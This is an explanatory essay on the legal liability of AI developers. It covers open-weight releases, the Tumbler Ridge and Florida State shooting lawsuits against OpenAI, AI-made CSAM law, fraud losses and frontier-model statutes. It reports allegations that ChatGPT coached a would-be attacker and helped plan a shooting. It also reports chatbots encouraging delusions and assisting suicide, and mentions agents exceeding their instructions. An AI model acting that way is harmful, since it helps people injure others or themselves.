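The main objection to releasing a model openly is that nobody can reverse the release. If a developer misjudges the model's risks, people with copies can keep misusing it for as long as it remains useful. The harm may also fall on someone who gained nothing from the release, such as a girl whose classmates use the model to sexualise her photograph.

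Moonshot argues that one more open model adds little risk if stronger ones are already public. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro was slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open model. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but as a general rule it sets no upper limit on danger, because the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises each time the closed models improve. DeepSeek could also justify its next model by pointing to Moonshot's.

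Open models differ greatly in risk, though the two sides often argue about them as a single group. A video generator that can depict both children and sex is very useful to an abuser, while a Māori speech model is almost useless to an abuser or a thief. Developers could decide case by case whether to make a model open if someone tested each one before release for the harms it might make easier. The IWF wants the British government to make such checks compulsory.

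Independent testers would need time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on its own service 12 days before it published the weights. AISI published its results on 8 December, 34 days after the model became available to download.

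## How courts and legislators hold developers responsible

Few laws specify which safeguards developers must use against violence or theft. Most legal pressure comes from lawsuits that injured people or state governments bring after harm has occurred. In lawsuits over attacks, courts have so far ruled mainly on procedure, so it is unclear which harms developers will have to pay for. Criminal law does cover most CSAM, but it is aimed mainly at offenders rather than developers.

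### What a claimant has to prove

Someone hurt by a chatbot's user can argue that the developer was negligent, that the chatbot was a defective product, or both.

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the harm. American courts don't usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime, although therapists, for example, may have to act when a patient threatens someone. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct increased the danger. Claimants suing OpenAI therefore emphasise what ChatGPT wrote as well as what the company failed to report.

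A product claim concerns the chatbot's design or warnings, and in many states the person suing doesn't have to prove carelessness. But a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia and eaten poisonous mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, a Florida federal judge let product claims proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies. The case settled before trial.

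A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. A tendency to agree with users, for example, is part of the design, but it causes harm only through the words the chatbot produces.

The claimant must also show that the fault probably caused the harm. If a report to the police would have had a 40% chance of preventing an attack, a claimant relying only on the missing report would normally recover nothing, rather than 40% of the damages. If the chance were 60%, they could recover full damages. The company can also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was the real cause, but this argument is weaker if the company could have foreseen the crime. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still blame the human attacker.

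European claimants may find product liability cases easier. An EU directive that member countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, a company can't reduce its liability to the victim just because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The claimant still has to prove a defect, although courts can presume one in some circumstances.

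### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim generally can't sue the network for publishing it. The law doesn't protect a company from claims over material it helped create.

A chatbot developer can argue that a reply depends on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. That argument might work when a chatbot quotes a web page, but it is much less persuasive when the model composes new advice for one person, because nobody else wrote that advice. OpenAI has nonetheless invoked Section 230 in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Particle News' *openai disputes liability in teen suicide case*.

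Section 230 applies more naturally when the claim concerns the user's own messages, but it may not protect the developer then either. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman said that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find women to rape, and failed to warn her. A federal appeals court let her sue because she wasn't asking the company to remove or edit anyone's posts. Similarly, a claim that OpenAI should have called the police doesn't ask it to remove or edit a user's messages.

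OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases cites users' "right to receive information and ideas", according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). This argument reflects a real interest, because if developers had to pay damages whenever a criminal used accurate information from a chatbot, they would probably stop answering historians' questions about violence.

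Protection for speech is weaker when the speech helps someone commit a particular crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals, which OpenAI does not accept. But ChatGPT was answering someone who had described wanting to kill people, while a publisher doesn't know who is reading its manual. The judge in *Garcia* declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

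### The Tumbler Ridge cases

Seven families sued OpenAI in California on 29 April 2026 over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that ChatGPT's design was inherently dangerous and that the company chose not to warn the police (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). His government filed its own suit later that month, and one judge now handles the cases together.

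The victims and relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. Aiding and abetting looks harder to prove, because it generally requires someone to have knowingly given substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social networks that terrorists had used, partly because the networks treated the terrorists like any other users. ChatGPT's replies were more personal than the networks' treatment of terrorists, but they don't show that any employee knew about them. OpenAI's employees did know about the first account, which they closed.

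The negligence claim is stronger. OpenAI's staff had read some of the violent messages, and NPR reports that the attacker opened her second account on the same device as the first. A jury might decide that a reasonable company would have noticed the second account.

OpenAI answers that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", EconoTimes reports. That second defence would be good if a reasonable company would have used the same threshold. The claimants can point out that OpenAI later changed its criteria, though the change doesn't prove that the earlier practice was negligent.

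Causation may be the harder problem for the claimants. British Columbia says one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), but the court may require proof that a call probably would have prevented it. The police had once removed guns from the attacker's home, so they were able and willing to intervene, but they had also returned them. Evidence from the officers about what they would have done with OpenAI's information could therefore decide this part of the case.

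OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. Many witnesses are there too, but witnesses to OpenAI's decisions are more likely to be in California.

Moving the cases from California to Canada could reduce the damages OpenAI has to pay, but the company would probably lose its defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Canada's Supreme Court has limited damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the limit is now worth roughly half a million Canadian dollars. A California jury could award an injured child far more.

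In the most important ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the quoted chats sealed, but allowed narrow redactions for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. The Canadian police had not asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. The parties had yet to argue over the complete logs.

Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT falls under the Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies may disclose users' messages. If other courts go further and rule that it doesn't, developers could give chats to the police without waiting for an emergency. Users would then depend much more on the companies' privacy promises.

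### The Florida State University cases

A woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. According to Law360, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing in part that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

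These claims look harder to win than the Tumbler Ridge ones. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff reviewed the gunman's account before the attack, so the claimants have to rely mostly on what ChatGPT wrote. Some of its answers gave facts he could easily have found elsewhere. The better argument is that a safely designed chatbot would have connected his questions about school shooters with his later question about operating a shotgun. Even then, the claimants would have to show that a refusal three minutes before the first shots would have changed what happened.

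On 13 April a federal judge denied OpenAI's early request to dismiss a suit about the Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled on whether the case improperly duplicated another one in state court and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

### What state governments allege

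In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failing to warn users of its dangers. In September a federal judge sent the case back to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Texas has also brought a consumer-protection case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Texas Sues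 OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Consumer law is useful to the states because it largely avoids the problem of causation. A state can win by proving that a company misled its customers, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death. Courts can then impose penalties and order changes. But a company can also comply by promising less in its advertising, without making its chatbot safer.

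Florida is conducting a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. To convict a company of helping with a murder, prosecutors would normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult if no employee knew about the conversation.

### Criminal law on AI-made CSAM

The law is clearest when an image shows an identifiable child. It varies more when the child is invented or when someone has a tool for making such images but no images.

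| | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of an identifiable child | Illegal to make, share or possess | Illegal to make, share or possess | Countries must ban it |
| Realistic image of an invented child | Illegal to make, share or possess | Illegal to make or share if obscene; private possession disputed | Countries must ban it, but may exempt some private use |
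| Drawing or cartoon | Illegal to possess if it meets a separate legal test | Illegal to make or share if obscene | Left to each country |
| AI tool made or adapted to produce CSAM | Banned by a 2026 Act | No offence aimed specifically at the tool | Under negotiation in March 2026 |

Britain has the broadest law of the three. According to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 introduced an offence of possessing AI models that can create CSAM, which was due to come into force on 29 June. The offence covers tools made or adapted for that purpose, including the fine-tuned models that offenders swap on forums. It shouldn't cover an ordinary image generator merely because someone could misuse it. This limit protects legitimate users, but a developer who carelessly releases a general-purpose model probably doesn't commit the offence either.

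The British law also applies to teenagers who use a nudify app on a classmate's photograph. YJLC, a legal centre for young people accused of crimes, warns that these teenagers may not know the software or the picture is illegal, and that adults may have coerced some of them. It recommends keeping many of these cases out of court. That seems right for a 14-year-old who deletes the picture when told to, although someone still needs to act on the victim's behalf.

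The US Constitution limits how far the law can ban sexual images of children who don't exist. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban CSAM even when it wasn't legally obscene, mainly because making it harmed a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court struck down a federal ban on computer-made sexual images that only appeared to show minors, because producing them created no victims. Congress responded the next year with new laws, including a ban on obscene images of minors, whether or not the child exists.

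Material is obscene if it appeals to a sexual interest that the community considers unhealthy, depicts sex in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. Realistic pictures of child abuse would usually meet that test. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-made images, but let the charges of making and sending them proceed. The government appealed.

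Prosecutors have a better argument for a wider ban than they had in 2002, because synthetic images can now pass for photographs and mislead the police, and offenders often train models on images of real abuse. In 2002 the court rejected the argument that a ban was justified because real and synthetic images were hard to tell apart, but the technology was much cruder then. The case against a wider ban is that it could also cover a serious film in which an adult actor plays a teenager.

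In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. This may keep a picture from spreading around a school, but it doesn't prevent people from making one.

The EU's current directive, from 2011, already covers realistic images of children. It lets countries exempt people who make such images of invented children purely for private use, if no real abuse images were used to make them and there is no risk of the images spreading. It isn't obvious how the exemption applies to images from a model that learned from thousands of abuse photographs but copied none of them. In March 2026, EU lawmakers were still negotiating a replacement for the directive. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’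 of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for a ban on creating, possessing and distributing all such images, as well as instructions and fine-tuned models for making them.

### Who pays for fraud

Prosecutors can charge fraud committed with AI under existing fraud laws. Who bears the loss usually depends on how the money left the victim's account.

In the United States, federal rules limit what consumers lose when someone makes an electronic payment without their permission. The rules usually don't cover payments that a scammer persuades the victim to send, so victims of romance scams often bear the whole loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most such victims up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The requirement covers payments between British accounts but not cryptocurrency or transfers abroad. EU negotiators agreed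 in November 2025 to make banks repay customers who are deceived by someone posing as their bank. An online platform that fails to remove a scam it knows about may then have to compensate the bank.

None of these rules makes the AI developer pay, even if its model generated every message. This is partly reasonable, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment, while a developer may see only a polite message to translate. But it also gives developers less financial reason to look for scammers, since the victim or the bank bears the loss.

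In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the AI writing service Rytr of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review-writing feature, but the commission withdrew the order in December 2025, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. A developer that knowingly helps a fraudster could still be liable under ordinary law, though it is difficult to prove that a company with millions of users knew what one of them was doing.

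In August 2026 a federal appeals court indicated that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the main US hacking law, according to a post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive. An extortionist who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers is clearly responsible for the break-in, but it is much less clear whom to blame when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

### What the laws on frontier models cover

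Laws written for the most capable models mostly address larger disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

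The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which the attacker killed eight people and wounded 27, falls below the casualty threshold, and advice about an ordinary gun isn't one of the listed ways a model can contribute. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 passes the financial threshold, but would count only if a frontier model contributed in one of those ways, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Thousands of small romance scams don't count as one incident, whatever their total cost. CSAM doesn't fit the definition. New York's RAISE Act also concentrates on catastrophic harm.

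The EU's AI Act goes a little further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. These reports could alert regulators to some attacks by individuals, but the Act doesn't require developers to identify would-be attackers or compensate victims.

### Whether liability makes companies look harder or look away

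The prospect of paying damages can give a company a reason to prevent harm or a reason not to find out about it, depending on the legal rule. Suppose ten users of a chatbot are going to attack people. Monitoring would identify six of them, and the police would stop four of those six. That leaves six attacks, including two by people the company had identified. If each attack for which the company is liable costs it $100 million, two possible rules have opposite effects:

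| Company is liable for | Cost if it doesn't monitor | Cost if it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by users it had identified | $0 | $200 million |
| Attacks that reasonable monitoring would have prevented | $400 million | $0 |

Under the first rule, the company saves $200 million by not looking, and four more attacks take place. The second rule rewards it for looking. Negligence law can work like the second rule, because failing to look may be careless. But claimants find it much easier to prove what a company did with a warning than what it would have found by searching. A rule based on knowledge would also favour developers of open-weight models, who never see what users type.

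The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that fear of liability discouraged OpenAI from telling the police. Johnson reports that, according to their complaint, doing so would have meant handing over logs of ChatGPT coaching a teenager, "exposing the company to catastrophic liability" and threatening its valuation. The September suits also allege that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public relations and policy work, or someone under him, overruled the safety team. Claims Journal (2026) reports that, according to the suits, the risk of deaths was treated as at most "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand".

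Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denies that public relations influenced it. He says the investigators report to him. The complaint makes its allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but don't claim direct knowledge. Internal messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

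The alleged motive is possible, but in hindsight it would have been a miscalculation. A report to the police might have embarrassed OpenAI, but its decision not to make one now features in 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and in a suit by a province. A company deciding in advance might see it differently. If one flagged user in 10,000 goes on to attack, and each attack costs the company $1 billion, staying silent about a typical flagged user has an expected cost of $100,000. A company that feared losing more than that by revealing its chatbot's replies would have a financial reason to stay silent.

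OpenAI has since reported more users to the authorities and restricted what ChatGPT says about violence. The lawsuits may have contributed to these changes, as may press coverage, threats from Canadian ministers and the company's own regret. Litigation has more clearly helped the public learn what happened, because the judge released chats that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed. Other developers could respond by improving their safeguards or by keeping fewer records that a court could release.

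Legislators could reduce companies' incentive to ignore signs of misuse by protecting them from liability when they report users in good faith, as US law already largely does for reports of CSAM. The protection should cover the report but not the chatbot's replies. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for months of dangerous advice by eventually reporting the user to the police.
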